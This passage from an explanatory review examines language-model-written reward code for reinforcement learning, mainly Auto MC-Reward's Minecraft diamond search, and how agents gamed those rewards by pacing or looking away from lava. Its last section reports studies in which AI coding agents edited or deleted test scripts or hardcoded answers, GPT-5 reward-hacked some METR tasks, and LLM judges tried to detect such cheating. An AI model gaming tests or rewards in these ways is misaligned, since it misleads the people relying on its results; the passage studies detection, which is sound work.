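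CARD matched or beat the expert rewards on 10 of 12 robot-arm tasks, and roughly matched or beat Eureka on all 12. It used about 14,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) per task, while a single Eureka search used about 663,000.

*R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from Auto MC-Reward's, handles the structure of the reward code separately from its numbers. It keeps a collection of modular reward functions. A language model edits them, and the system also swaps modules between them. To set the numbers, language models write a panel of *critics*, small programs that compare short segments of trajectories and pick the better one. Unlike Auto MC-Reward's Reward Critic, which reviews code, these critics evaluate behaviour.

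R\* keeps a comparison between two segments if at least three of five critics agree, then adjusts the numbers in the reward function to fit the comparisons it kept. On eight robot tasks, its agents learned faster than Eureka's and succeeded more often. But the vote may be a weak safeguard. Unless critics can abstain or declare a tie, at least three of the five will always agree, so the vote filters out nothing. Critics written by language models may also contain the same mistake about the task, which would make their agreement weak evidence that a comparison is correct.

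*Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) also uses rankings, along with feedback from the robot's attempts, to correct the numbers in reward code. In one experiment that started from Text2Reward's drafts, changing the numbers periodically during training consistently improved final performance compared with keeping them fixed.

### Keeping more than the latest draft

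To save space in the prompt, Eureka shows GPT-4 only the best draft from the latest round and its statistics. If all 16 revisions are worse than the draft they came from, the next round still builds on the best of them. Unlike Auto MC-Reward, though, Eureka keeps the best draft from the whole search and returns it at the end.

Chang and colleagues' R²E keeps the five best reward functions from all rounds so far and replaces the weakest whenever a new one scores higher. The language model works from this pool under three sets of instructions, which tell it to try something new, make cautious improvements, or combine two existing functions. R²E favours new ideas in early rounds and refinement in later ones.

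On the six IsaacGym tasks, R²E had an average normalised score of 2.49, compared with 1.46 for Eureka. RF-Agent, which searches a tree of drafts, scored 2.15. R²E and RF-Agent both differ from Eureka in more than their memory of old drafts, so these scores don't show how much that memory contributed.

CARD keeps the whole conversation in its prompt, but this doesn't prevent bad revisions. A third revision made performance considerably worse on two tasks, pressing a handle and turning a tap. Sun and colleagues suspect that further editing introduced unwanted changes once the reward was good. They suggest fewer revisions for simple tasks and more for difficult ones.

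*Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) describes a more selective form of memory, a table of which quantities from the environment earlier drafts used and how successful they were. The method also asks the language model to reconcile the user's task description with experts' success criteria, which could help with contradictory instructions such as those for DoorCloseInward.

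Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) object in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that systems like Eureka typically rely on coarse signals such as success rates. The objection also applies to R²E, which has a larger memory but still uses the task score to decide which drafts to keep. If that score leaves out something people care about, such as the humanoid's gait, remembering more high-scoring drafts won't correct the omission.

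### Minecraft after Auto MC-Reward

No later Minecraft system appears to do what Auto MC-Reward does, which is to write reward code, train an agent on it and revise the code based on the agent's behaviour. *RL-GPT* (2024) combines a language model with reinforcement learning in Minecraft, but the code its model writes controls the agent's actions.

The most similar systems use simpler games. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which players gather materials and make tools. In *DSADF* (2025), GPT-4o divides a Crafter task into smaller ones and assigns rewards to them. *SCALAR* (2026) is closer to Auto MC-Reward, with a language model writing a reward function for each skill the agent has to learn. It uses Craftax Classic, another simplified game with trees, iron and diamonds. The reward function has a sparse part and a dense part, as in Auto MC-Reward, but the dense part is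 optional. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), a language model instead designs practice worlds and tasks to prepare agents for the full game of Craftax.

Nobody seems to have applied Eureka's search to Minecraft, perhaps partly because it needs hundreds of training runs per task. Ma and colleagues used a simulator that can make robot training up to a thousand times faster. With it, each search took less than a day on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors.

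Many Minecraft goals also lack a fitness function. Ma and colleagues, citing MineDojo, warn that open-ended tasks may not have one. They suggest that a model able to interpret video could watch the agent and write the comments a person would otherwise provide. Auto MC-Reward's Trajectory Analyzer already does something similar, using written records instead of video.

| System | What the writer receives | What judges success | Is a person in the loop? |
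|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MC-Reward, by Li and colleagues | Advice from a language model that has read failed attempts | The environment's success criterion | No |
| Eureka, by Ma and colleagues | The best draft, its score and the values of each reward term | The fitness function | No |
| Eureka with human comments | A person's description of what to change | The person | Yes |
| Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues | A user's comments on videos | The benchmark's success test, or people watching | For revisions |
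| CARD, by Sun and colleagues | Training statistics and comparisons between attempts | The environment's success test | No |
| R\*, by Li, Hao and colleagues | Existing reward functions to edit; critics' votes set the numbers | Model-written critics during tuning; task success in the final comparison | No |
| R²E, by Chang and colleagues | High-scoring drafts from any round, with their scores | The task score | No |

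## How much did the written rewards improve Minecraft agents?

In the diamond search, reinforcement learning with GPT-4's reward code raised the imitation policy's success rate from 38.9% to 45.2%. Li and colleagues also trained an agent with MineCLIP, the learned reward that compares screen images with a sentence, and it succeeded in 40.5% of attempts. The agent with only the sparse reward succeeded in 0.5%.

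On the tree task, agents succeeded 73.4% of the time with the written reward, compared with 65.6% with MineCLIP. On a similar task, getting within two metres of a cow, they succeeded 56.3% of the time with the written reward and 44.9% without it.

The largest gain in the diamond search was in escaping lava, which the agent did 70.0% of the time with the written reward and 46.8% of the time without it. The gain in diamonds found was much smaller, which makes sense because an agent that escapes lava still has to find a diamond before time runs out.

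Death rates are harder to interpret. The sparse-reward agent died in only 1.5% of its attempts, but Li and colleagues explain in a footnote that it survived by standing still. It is also unclear how close an agent had to get to a diamond to count as finding it, because the task definition and GPT-4's prompt both require it to come within two metres, while another passage gives the distance as one metre.

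### Tasks the agent had never practised

The imitation policy had never practised approaching an animal. In supplementary experiments, Li and colleagues gave it 2,000 steps to get within two metres of a pig, a sheep or a chicken, and 4,000 steps to kill a cow and collect beef or leather. They then used written rewards to train agents for the same four tasks.

| Task | Imitation policy: success | Imitation policy: average steps | Written reward: success | Written reward: average steps |
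|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach a pig | 25.0% | 1,664 | 67.3% | 830 |
| Approach a sheep | 23.5% | 1,734 | 60.6% | 1,024 |
| Approach a chicken | 36.4% | 1,496 | 54.5% | 1,391 |
| Kill a cow | 13.3% | 3,522 | 40.8% | 3,133 |

These gains are far larger than the one in the diamond search. If a failed attempt counts as the full 4,000 steps, the imitation policy's successful cow kills took about 400 steps on average, and the trained agent's took about 1,900. This suggests that the imitation policy succeeded mainly when a cow was already close, while the trained agent also reached cows that took much longer to find. It also fits the researchers' impression from the videos that the imitation policy was mostly lucky.

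However, the only comparison for these four tasks is with the imitation policy, which is easy to beat because it has never practised them. Any reward that pointed the agent towards pigs might have achieved much of the same improvement. None of the comparisons so far uses dense reward code written by a person, which is the standard that Ma and colleagues used for Eureka.

Li and colleagues also tried the system in MiniGrid, where an agent has to cross a nine-by-nine room without stepping into lava. They used two versions, with one and three streams of lava. The written reward did better than MiniGrid's own sparse reward. The researchers present this result as a graph and call the experiment preliminary.

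Their comparison of language models, in which Mistral Medium beat GPT-4, is narrower still. It covers only the death in lava, a failure with an obvious cause, and it measures the models' answers rather than the performance of agents trained on their code. It therefore gives little evidence about which model would write the best rewards over several rounds, and Li and colleagues hope for a more comprehensive evaluation.

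### What each review added

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Li and colleagues repeated the diamond search with some of the language-model roles removed:

| Roles in use | Success rate | Difference from the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Designer alone | 35.1% | −3.8 points |
| Designer and Reward Critic | 40.5% | +1.6 points |
| Designer and Trajectory Analyzer | 43.1% | +4.2 points |
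| All three | 45.2% | +6.3 points |

With the Designer alone, reinforcement learning on GPT-4's unreviewed reward produced a much better agent than the sparse reward did. However, that agent was still worse than the imitation policy it started from.

Code review by the Critic raised the success rate to 40.5%, the same as MineCLIP's. Trajectory review by the Analyzer helped more, even without the Critic. The two kinds of review seem to overlap, since the Critic added 5.4 points to the Designer alone but only 2.1 once the Analyzer was in use. This is possibly because some mistakes the Critic would catch in the code also show up in the agent's behaviour, where the Analyzer can find them after a wasted training run.

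### How much of this could be luck?

The tables give success rates to a tenth of a percentage point but don't give margins of error, the number of training runs or the number of test attempts. If the sparse-reward agent's 0.5% success rate is a simple proportion, the agent must have made at least 182 attempts, because one success in fewer attempts would round to 0.6% or more.

Suppose Li and colleagues tested every agent 200 times. The 6.3-point gain over the imitation policy would then have a 95% margin of error of almost 10 points in either direction, and the true gain could be zero. The number of attempts needed to rule out zero depends on the size of the difference:

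| Comparison | Difference | Attempts needed per agent |
|---|---|---|
| All three roles against the Designer alone | 10.1 points | About 180 |
| All three roles against the imitation policy | 6.3 points | About 470 |
| Designer alone against the imitation policy | 3.8 points | About 1,200 |
| All three roles against Designer and Analyzer | 2.1 points | About 4,300 |

The evidence that some kind of review helped is therefore fairly good, but the Critic's extra contribution beyond the Analyzer's could easily be noise, and so could the Designer's apparent harm to the imitation policy. The results for pigs, sheep and killing cows are much more reliable, because 20 attempts per agent would be enough to detect differences that large.

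These calculations account only for chance in the test attempts. Chance also affects training, as Fan and colleagues found when agents trained on the same Minecraft reward reached very different success rates. GPT-4 can also write different reward functions from the same prompt. If each row of the ablation comes from a single run of the revision loop, one lucky draft could account for several points.

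### The whole route to a diamond

Li and colleagues also tested the full task, in which the agent must obtain every item along the way, from logs and a wooden pickaxe to smelted iron. In forests, the success rate rose from 28.8% with imitation alone to 36.5% with the written rewards.

On plains, the success rate rose from 0% to 28.1%. The agent needs wood first, and trees are scarce there, so the imitation policy probably failed at the first stage. If so, a reward for finding trees made the rest of the task possible, and this may be the most useful thing the written rewards did.

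Li and colleagues compare the forest result with those of other systems, but the systems differ too much to rank. Their network only gathers materials, and none of its 14 actions, such as walking forward or turning left, crafts anything. Other agents had to operate the game's crafting menus with a mouse, or used programs that read block positions directly.

The table of systems lists DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning agent that used no human recordings, with a success rate of 0.01%. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced DreamerV3, reports that every DreamerV3 agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps. The two results are compatible because an agent may find a diamond at some point during training and still fail in almost every episode. DreamerV3 also had to learn to play from scratch, whereas Li and colleagues began with a policy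 that could already mine.

Even the figure for humans is uncertain. The same table gives it as 50%, but *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of 15% for players who had 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe.

### Minecraft diamonds since 2023

Several later agents have found diamonds, but none of those described here trained on reward code written by a language model. Some learn from recordings of people playing. Others are language models that play by writing programs or calling ready-made tools, without reinforcement learning on the task.

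*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the first agent to get diamonds after learning only from recordings. The agent used 2,541 hours of human play to build a model that predicts what will appear on the screen after each action, then practised inside that model. It was rewarded only for completing each of 20 tasks, such as obtaining an item, and the rewards came from events already marked in the recordings. In 1,000 episodes, each an hour long and starting with an empty inventory, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time.

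Ryu and colleagues raised the diamond rate to 5.5% with Mirror, which generates a video of what a skilled player would do next and translates it into mouse and keyboard actions. This figure is also rough, since it comes from seven successes in 128 episodes.

Another version of Mirror trained without any rewards or recorded actions. It had to try buttons in the game to work out which ones would reproduce the generated video. It made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of episodes but never obtained a diamond. After about the same amount of practice, DreamerV3 had made an iron pickaxe in 1.7% of episodes, even though it had rewards, simplified crafting and faster mining.

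This approach can also handle goals that have no existing reward function. After learning from videos of people doing the task, Mirror succeeded 36% of the time at making a beautiful waterfall and taking a well-composed picture of it. It failed every attempt at building an animal pen or a village house.

The later agents' rates of 0.7% and 5.5% are lower than the 36.5% that Li and colleagues reported in 2023, but their task was harder. Dreamer 4 and Mirror play from screen images and craft through the game's menus. Mirror chooses a mouse movement and one of more than 4,000 button combinations 20 times a second.

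Language models that act through software tools have gone much further. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four copies of a Google model started with nothing and had diamonds within two hours. They killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 605 deaths. The agents wrote 2,783 short programs to control their characters through Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, and read the results as text. Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, which doesn't show how often such a team would finish the game.

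Mineflayer also makes diamonds easier to find. Its standard search function searches all the parts of the world that the game has loaded, including blocks buried in rock. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCraft*, measured how much this helps by giving language models the same tools in the same worlds, once with access to hidden blocks and once with only what was in the character's line of sight.

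Each run lasted an hour of game time. With access to hidden blocks, three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs. Under the line-of-sight rule, which removed that access, the same models succeeded in 32% to 40%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested, reached a diamond in 72% of runs under this rule. A better model could therefore make up much of the difference, but it still did worse than the weaker models with access to hidden blocks.

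Yi and colleagues also ran the diamond stage on its own, making it the closest later counterpart to the search in Auto MC-Reward. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, one of the mid-sized models, completed the stage in 11 of 30 attempts under the line-of-sight rule and in all 30 when it had access to hidden blocks. Human operators using the same tools under the line-of-sight rule completed it in 22 of 30 attempts.

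Even the restricted agents could see in every direction at once and received the exact type of each visible block. When the researchers limited DeepSeek's view to a 110-degree cone, the share of full runs that reached a diamond fell from 32% to 10%. Li and colleagues' agent had a view only 70 degrees wide.

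## How did agents game the reward in the diamond search, and what did each repair do?

In the diamond search, agents twice learned to do well under the reward code without looking for diamonds. Li and colleagues describe what happened over three rounds of the revision loop:

| Round | What the Trajectory Analyzer noticed | What the Reward Designer changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent was walking back and forth | Rewarded the agent for reaching places it had not visited |
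| 2 | The agent was dying in lava | Penalized the agent for having lava in view |
| 3 | The agent was looking up so that it couldn't see lava | Penalized the agent for tilting its head too far |

A *repair* is a change to the reward code meant to close a loophole. *Relocation* happens when a repair stops one form of gaming but makes another rewarding. Both depend on *detection*, which means someone noticing the gaming. Only rounds 1 and 3 began with gaming. In round 2 the agent was dying, which earned it no reward.

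### Pacing in the tunnel

An early version of the reward included a term for movement, and the agent learned to pace instead of exploring. In a short excerpt from its record, six positions alternate between two points one metre apart. Pacing earned reward, so training made it more frequent. Li and colleagues describe this as deceiving the reward function, though it didn't require any intent to deceive.

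The excerpt is probably simplified. Its coordinates are all whole numbers, although the agent needs five steps to cover a metre, and they put the agent 37 metres above the level where the diamond search begins.

Li and colleagues don't calculate how much reward an agent could earn by pacing, but it can be estimated from the facts in their prompt. Suppose the agent earns 0.1 for each step on which it has moved. To tunnel forward one metre, it has to break two blocks, because the tunnel must be two blocks high to walk through. Each block takes 60 steps to break, and walking the metre takes another five. Over those 125 steps, a digging agent moves on only five and earns 0.5, while a pacing agent moves on all 125 and earns 12.5.

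The finished reward for approaching a cow contains a term of this kind, which adds 1 if the agent has moved at all and subtracts 1 if it hasn't. This version would be even worse in a tunnel, where a digging agent would lose 0.1 on each of the 120 steps it spent breaking blocks. It does less harm on open plains, where an agent can walk in a straight line without stopping to dig, so exploring earns as much as pacing. But the agent can still collect this reward by pacing, a loophole that the Designer closed in the diamond search.

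The repair in round 1 rewarded the agent only when it reached a new place, so it got no reward for walking back over the same ground. Similarly, MineDojo's reward for milking a cow never counts the same approach to the cow twice.

How well this works depends on what the code counts as the same place. The full records give positions to a hundredth of a metre. In the last 32 steps of one failed attempt, the agent sank less than a metre into lava and hardly moved otherwise, yet it occupied 31 different positions. Code that compared exact coordinates would have rewarded the agent at almost every step as it sank. If the code rounded positions to the nearest metre, it would have counted only two places.

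Li and colleagues mention no further pacing, so round 1 looks like detection followed by a successful repair.

### A penalty for seeing lava

In round 2, the Analyzer found that the agent was dying in lava. An agent with a reason to dig is more likely to meet lava than one that paces in a finished tunnel.

The reward already included a penalty for losing health. Li and colleagues say this wasn't enough to teach the agent to avoid lava, but they don't explain why. It may partly be that the penalty came too late, because the agent loses health only once it is burning. The short training run may also have included too few deaths for the agent to learn from.

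The reward code may have missed some deaths. Both the first draft and the published function count the agent as dead only if its health is exactly 0, and the prompt describes health as a whole number. But in the printed record of an agent that died in lava, the final health reading is 0.5. If the reward code received the same reading, it never applied the penalty for dying. Alternatively, the system may have recorded 0.5 just before the agent's health reached zero.

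By penalizing the sight of lava, the Designer gave the agent a warning before it got hurt. In the published code, GPT-4's comment on this rule reads "If the agent is close to lava, give a negative reward". The condition underneath checks something else, which is whether lava appears anywhere in the list of visible blocks. That list covers everything in the agent's view up to 64 metres away. The Reward Critic approved the line despite the mismatch, which has several consequences:

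- Lava 60 metres away across a cave costs the agent as much as lava at its feet.
- An agent that backs away while watching the lava loses as much reward as one that walks towards it.
- Lava beside or behind the agent costs nothing if the agent can't see it.

The sign rule adds another problem. Before the change, an agent lost nothing for seeing lava from a safe distance and 0.1 for each step on which it got hurt. After the change, the dense half of the code comes to −1 when the agent sees lava and −2 when it sees lava and is burning. The sign rule turns both into −0.1, so an agent already looking at lava loses no extra dense reward by stepping into it, although it still risks the penalty for dying.

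The Designer could have checked the distance to the lava, since the list includes distances and the same function uses them to test whether a diamond is close enough. A distance check would have dealt with lava on the far side of a cave, but an agent could still have avoided the penalty by looking away from lava right beside it.

To prevent that, the code would have to record where the lava was. It could calculate the position from the lava's distance and angles and the agent's own position, then store it in the memory dictionary. The agent would then lose reward for staying near the lava even when facing away. The stored position could still go out of date, because lava flows.

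### Looking away from the lava

Agents trained with the lava penalty learned to look up or down until the lava was out of view. Li and colleagues report that the agents could then no longer explore effectively. In their example, the agent sees lava while looking straight ahead, then tilts its head up 45 degrees and sees none.

Looking up hides the lava because the agent sees only 30 degrees above and below the centre of its view. Each turn is 15 degrees, so after three upward turns the lowest visible point is 15 degrees above the horizontal, and lava straight ahead is out of view. Turning aside from the same lava also takes three turns, because the view extends 35 degrees to each side. Looking up and turning aside therefore take the same number of steps, and under the lava rule both end with a reward of 0.

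Over a longer period, looking up could even be the better choice. An agent that turns aside and keeps digging may uncover more lava, while one that looks at the ceiling is unlikely to see any. The reward for reaching new places does little to offset this. If the agent earns 0.1 for each metre of tunnel and each metre takes 125 steps to dig, the total discounted reward for digging forever is only about 0.04, less than the 0.1 penalty for a single step with lava in view.

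Li and colleagues blame "excessive punishment" of lava. At 20 steps a second, it would take about half a second for the total lava penalty to exceed the penalty for dying. The Designer had to change when the penalty applied rather than its size, because the sign rule would turn even a penalty of 0.01 into −0.1.

Round 2 is the closest of the three to relocation. Agents had been dying in lava, and after the lava rule they stared at the ceiling instead. But dying in lava was a failure, not gaming, so the rule created a loophole rather than moving an existing one.

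The agent trained with only the sparse reward also ended up with its head tilted up, even though it had no penalty for seeing lava, so looking up doesn't by itself prove that an agent is exploiting the lava rule. A comparison of how often agents looked up with and without lava nearby would be better evidence, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

### How the pitch limit broke a tie

In round 3, the Designer added a limit on *pitch*, the angle at which the agent looks up or down. The published diamond reward includes this limit, subtracting 2 if pitch is below 0 or above 45 degrees. The rest of its dense half is the lava rule and the first draft's rules for approaching a diamond and losing health, each of which adds or subtracts 1.

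In the printed records, pitch increases as the agent looks down, so the rule lets the agent look anywhere from straight ahead to 45 degrees below the horizontal. The prompts for the Designer and the Analyzer list pitch and yaw (the compass direction the agent faces) in opposite orders, so the rule would limit yaw instead of pitch if the code received positions in the Analyzer's order.

The values in the next table don't appear in the paper. They come from applying the sign rule to the published code, with and without the pitch limit, for an agent with steady health and no diamond in view.

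| What the agent does | Reward per step without the pitch limit | Reward per step with the pitch limit |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead with lava in view | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Looks up so that the lava is out of view | 0 | −0.1 |
| Turns aside so that the lava is out of view | 0 | 0 |

Without the limit, looking up and turning aside both earn 0, so the reward doesn't favor turning aside, the useful response. With the limit, looking up gets the same penalty as looking at the lava, while turning aside still earns 0.

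Li and colleagues report that agents then turned left or right and kept searching for diamonds. In one example, the agent breaks a block, sees lava behind it and turns left to avoid it. In their video of a complete diamond run, they point out two moments, lasting seven and six seconds, when the agent avoids lava. These examples show that an agent could avoid lava but not how often it did. The higher rate of escape from lava with the written reward is better evidence, but it doesn't separate the effects of the three rounds.

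In round 3, the agent still avoids the penalty by getting the lava out of view, although the round seems to be another case of detection and repair. Turning aside is more useful than looking up because it leaves the agent facing a wall it can dig through. But the agent could still step sideways or backwards into the lava without first receiving a penalty.

The limit also discourages the agent from looking for diamonds high in the walls or roof of a cave, because an agent that looks up while approaching a diamond loses 0.1 despite making progress. Subtracting 1 instead of 2 for a bad pitch would have given the same values in the table, so the choice of 2 matters only when the agent is also earning reward, as in this case.

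### What the published reward leaves open

Li and colleagues say that agents looked up or down to avoid seeing lava, but the published limit still lets them look down by 45 degrees. At that angle, the top of the agent's view is 15 degrees below the horizontal, so lava straight ahead at eye level is out of sight and the agent earns 0. Nearby lava on the floor would usually remain visible, so this loophole is narrower than the one the Designer closed.

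Closing this loophole completely would be awkward because agents also look down to mine. In one printed attempt, the agent collects a cobblestone block with its pitch at exactly 45 degrees. The penalty for drifting from the imitation policy would also do little to prevent this kind of exploit, since looking down is part of normal digging.

An agent can also earn 0 by standing still and facing stone. It has little chance of finding a diamond that way, but it avoids uncovering more lava. The published reward doesn't encourage it to start digging unless it has already learned to expect a diamond soon.

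The imitation policy may have kept agents digging, since digging is common in the recorded play. But the penalty for drifting from that play apparently didn't stop the agent with only the sparse reward from learning to stand still.

A reward for reaching new places would give the agent at least a small reason to dig. The Designer added one in round 1, but the published function has no such term, and Li and colleagues don't say why. The Designer may have deleted it while rewriting the code in a later round.

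Another possible explanation is that the published function comes from a separate run of the revision loop, in which the agent had no movement reward to exploit and the Designer never needed to add a reward for new places. The comments at the top of the function match, word for word, those in the exchange with GPT-4 that Li and colleagues print in full. In that exchange, the first draft had no reward for movement and the first revision dealt with lava.

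## Can a model find gaming by reading what the agent did?

Each repair in the diamond search began with the Trajectory Analyzer working out what the agent was doing wrong. Li and colleagues gave it only records of the last 32 steps from each of up to ten failed attempts and the success rate for the whole test.

For each step, a record contains the agent's action, its position, the direction it was facing, any change in its inventory and a space for the reward. The printed examples also list the nearest blocks in view. Each record ends with the agent's final health and inventory, the block under its feet and whether it died.

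At 20 steps a second, 32 steps last 1.6 seconds. A diamond search can last 50 minutes.

### What fits into 32 steps

A record of only the last 1.6 seconds is most useful when the agent dies, because whatever killed it is usually still nearby. When an agent runs out of time, those seconds may have nothing to do with why it failed. Li and colleagues' results with some of the roles removed fit this pattern. Adding the Analyzer to the Reward Designer raised the rate of escape from lava from 30.4% to 64.8%, but raised the success rate by only 8 points.

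Pacing shows up in the 32-step record if the agent doesn't go far. The agent covers 0.2 metres a step, so stepping forwards and backwards between two points a metre apart takes ten steps per round trip, and the record contains three round trips. If the points are more than 3.2 metres apart, it doesn't contain even one. Circling takes longer because the agent turns only 15 degrees at a time. A full circle takes 24 turns, which leaves eight steps for walking, or 1.6 metres. If the circle is any larger, the agent seems to be on its way somewhere.

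A fixed gaze is easy to spot because the record gives the agent's pitch at every step, but the reason for it may be missing. Once an agent has spent 32 steps looking up to avoid seeing lava, the steps on which it saw the lava are no longer in the record.

Normal digging can also look like a fault. Breaking a block takes 60 steps, so a record may show an agent attacking 32 times with no change in its position or inventory. An agent attacking something it can't reach could leave the same record.

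Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their conclusion. They blame the context length of language models, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and say that the cut "hinders the analysis of long-term failures". Their examples are an agent that doesn't explore new areas and one that circles around lava. The first resembles the pacing exploit from round 1, which the Analyzer probably caught only because the agent paced over such a short distance.

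The printed records use about 80 characters a step, so the record of a full search would be nearly five million characters long. But a list with one position from every 2,000 steps would have only 30 entries, fewer than the list the Analyzer already gets, and would usually show whether the agent was going anywhere.

A single average, such as the distance an agent travelled, would help too. Li and colleagues found that the agent trained with the sparse reward travelled 16.8 metres on average, compared with 142.8 for the agent trained with the full system. The Analyzer's prompt doesn't include these distances.

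### Failure or gaming?

An agent that paces because pacing earns reward and one that paces because it has learned nothing can leave the same record of positions and actions. A reviewer has to know what the agent was rewarded for to tell them apart.

The Analyzer's input doesn't include the reward code. The Analyzer is prompted to give likely reasons for failure and inefficiency and to advise on strategy, but not to consider whether the agent might be exploiting the reward.

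Even so, Li and colleagues write that in round 1 the Analyzer found the agent taking a shortcut to increase its reward. The Analyzer could have worked this out from the reward values, if they showed 0.1 for every step of pacing. But in the one exchange with the Analyzer printed in full, the reward lists for both attempts are empty. The Analyzer may have received the values in round 1, or it may have reported only the pacing and the researchers supplied the explanation.

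Because the Analyzer doesn't see the reward code, it could also give useless advice. Li and colleagues describe a mistake the Reward Critic might catch, in which the Designer writes a penalty for lava but calls it "magma", a name the game doesn't use. The penalty would never apply, and agents would go on dying in lava. The Analyzer would then recommend discouraging the agent from approaching lava, which the code was already meant to do.

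The Analyzer doesn't receive records of successful attempts either. If an agent paces for 40 minutes and then happens to find a diamond, or reaches one almost dead after repeatedly walking into danger, the attempt counts as a success and the system doesn't send the record. The researchers concluded that most of the imitation policy's successes at approaching cows were luck after watching the videos, and the Analyzer couldn't have reached that conclusion from failures alone.

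Some robotics systems give their models more of this information. Eureka reports the value of each reward term during training, and CARD compares successful attempts with failed ones. With that feedback, a movement reward that keeps rising while the success rate stays at zero would at least look suspicious.

### One death and one silent failure

The exchange printed in full covers two failed attempts to find a diamond. In the first, the agent died in lava.

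Lava is the only block in view throughout the 32 steps, and it is never more than 0.41 metres away. The record starts after the mistake, when the agent is already sinking, so it doesn't show whether the agent walked into the lava, dug into it or fell in while facing the other way.

Seven of the agent's 32 actions were steps or jumps, so the Analyzer wasn't quite right when it wrote that the agent had done nothing to avoid the lava or move away. Those seven actions moved the agent about 12 centimetres sideways. It may have been trying to climb out or just acting at random. For most of the other actions, it attacked or did nothing.

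If the agent backed into the lava without seeing it, the penalty the Designer added for having lava in view would have come too late to help. A longer record could have shown whether this happened.

In the second attempt, the agent was at full health. It collected two pieces of cobblestone, moved forward about a metre and started attacking the stone in front of it. This looks like ordinary tunnelling. The Analyzer didn't mention this attempt.

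The agent was still alive when its search failed, so it had presumably run out of time. It was carrying 193 blocks or pieces of stone, cobblestone, coal and dirt. At 60 steps each, digging them out would have taken 11,580 steps, less than a fifth of the 60,000 allowed. Unless it left a lot of blocks behind, the agent spent most of its time on something else, perhaps walking through caves or pacing up and down. The Analyzer could not do this calculation, because neither the record nor the prompt gives the length of the attempt or the time limit.

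The empty reward lists also hid a mistake in the code. These agents had trained on the draft that swapped the two weights, so each injury subtracted 1 from their reward instead of 0.1. If the lists had been filled in, they would have shown −1 whenever the agent got hurt. But the Analyzer's prompt doesn't explain the sign rule, so it would have had no reason to flag the −1, and the Designer, which is given the rule, is not given the records.

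### Captions instead of records

The researchers also tried replacing the written records and the success rate with a description of the screen. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, described the last few frames of a failed diamond search in detail, and the Analyzer worked from that description. This approach should be easier to move to other games, since it doesn't need a program that can read out positions and block types.

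In the printed example, GPT-4V describes a player digging through stone when lava appears behind a broken block. In the caption, the player "quickly steps back to avoid getting burned", then looks at the lava from different angles, probably searching for a way around it, and perhaps tries to block it with cobblestone.

Much of the caption is guesswork about what the player wants. The agent's logged actions for this attempt aren't printed with it, so a reader can't check whether the agent stepped back. GPT-4V had been told it was looking at a player, and it described what a sensible player would be doing.

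That habit could hide gaming. An agent that tilts its head to get lava out of view also looks in different directions near lava, so GPT-4V might describe it as cautious. The Analyzer would then get a description of an agent that understood the danger. In this example, the Analyzer concluded that the player seemed aware of the danger but hadn't been careful enough.

The caption didn't include how the attempt ended, so the researchers asked the Analyzer to suppose that the player had died. It attributed the death to the lava and gave a long list of advice for human players, including carrying a water bucket and listening for the sound of lava, though neither the agent nor the reward code receives sound. The advice from the written records was short enough to turn into a line of code.

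This example doesn't include a success rate for agents trained with the captions, so it doesn't show whether the captions worked better or worse than the records.

Underground scenes may be hard for vision models. Li and colleagues think the learned reward MineCLIP did little for the diamond search because underground scenes look so alike. A model that writes captions might also have trouble telling one stretch of tunnel from another, and so might not notice when an agent returns to a place it has already been.

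### How well do models judge coding agents?

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how well language models recognise gaming by coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. The agents had to solve 154 difficult problems from programming contests. Each problem came in a folder with test cases and a script to run them. The agents could edit everything in the folder, so they could cheat by writing the expected answers into their solutions or by changing the tests.

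For nine of the problems, the tests were wrong or rejected some correct answers, so an agent might have had no honest way to pass. Gabor and colleagues call these problems ambiguous and analyse them separately.

They compared three ways to detect gaming, then reviewed the flagged solutions themselves:

| Method | What it checks | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | The problem and the agent's final solution | With GPT-5 as judge, three false alarms and two missed cases |
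| Held-out tests | Whether a solution that passes the visible tests also passes tests the agent never saw | Four of the 14 solutions it flagged were honest mistakes, and three that didn't really solve the problem passed every test |
| Edit detection | Changes to the test files | In all six runs it flagged, the agent's solution was correct |

In five of the six runs flagged by edit detection, Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it edited the script, which the researchers counted as gaming even though the solution was correct. A judge that reads only the solution couldn't have detected that edit.

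Gabor and colleagues conclude that the judges were highly effective when the case was clear and that held-out tests added little. On the 145 unambiguous problems, the GPT-5 judge missed no gaming and raised one false alarm. However, Codex and Claude Code, the two agents used to compare the judges, produced only four clear cases of gaming on these problems. A judge that missed half of all such cases would have about a 6% chance of catching all four. The researchers also checked only some of the solutions that no method had flagged, so they may have missed other cases.

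As judges, GPT-3.5 missed all four clear cases and GPT-4-turbo missed one. Auto MC-Reward's Analyzer ran on GPT-4, so a newer model might do better with the same records. *EvilGenie* includes newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, as agents but not as judges.

Judges seem to do worse on more complicated work. Gabor and colleagues cite results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that GPT-5 had gamed the reward in 18 of 789 attempts at its tasks. METR's method missed 16.7% of gaming cases and raised false alarms on 4.6% of honest attempts. If both rates apply to those 789 attempts, the method caught 15 cases of gaming and raised about 35 false alarms, because honest attempts far outnumbered gamed ones.

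### Detecting gaming from statistics

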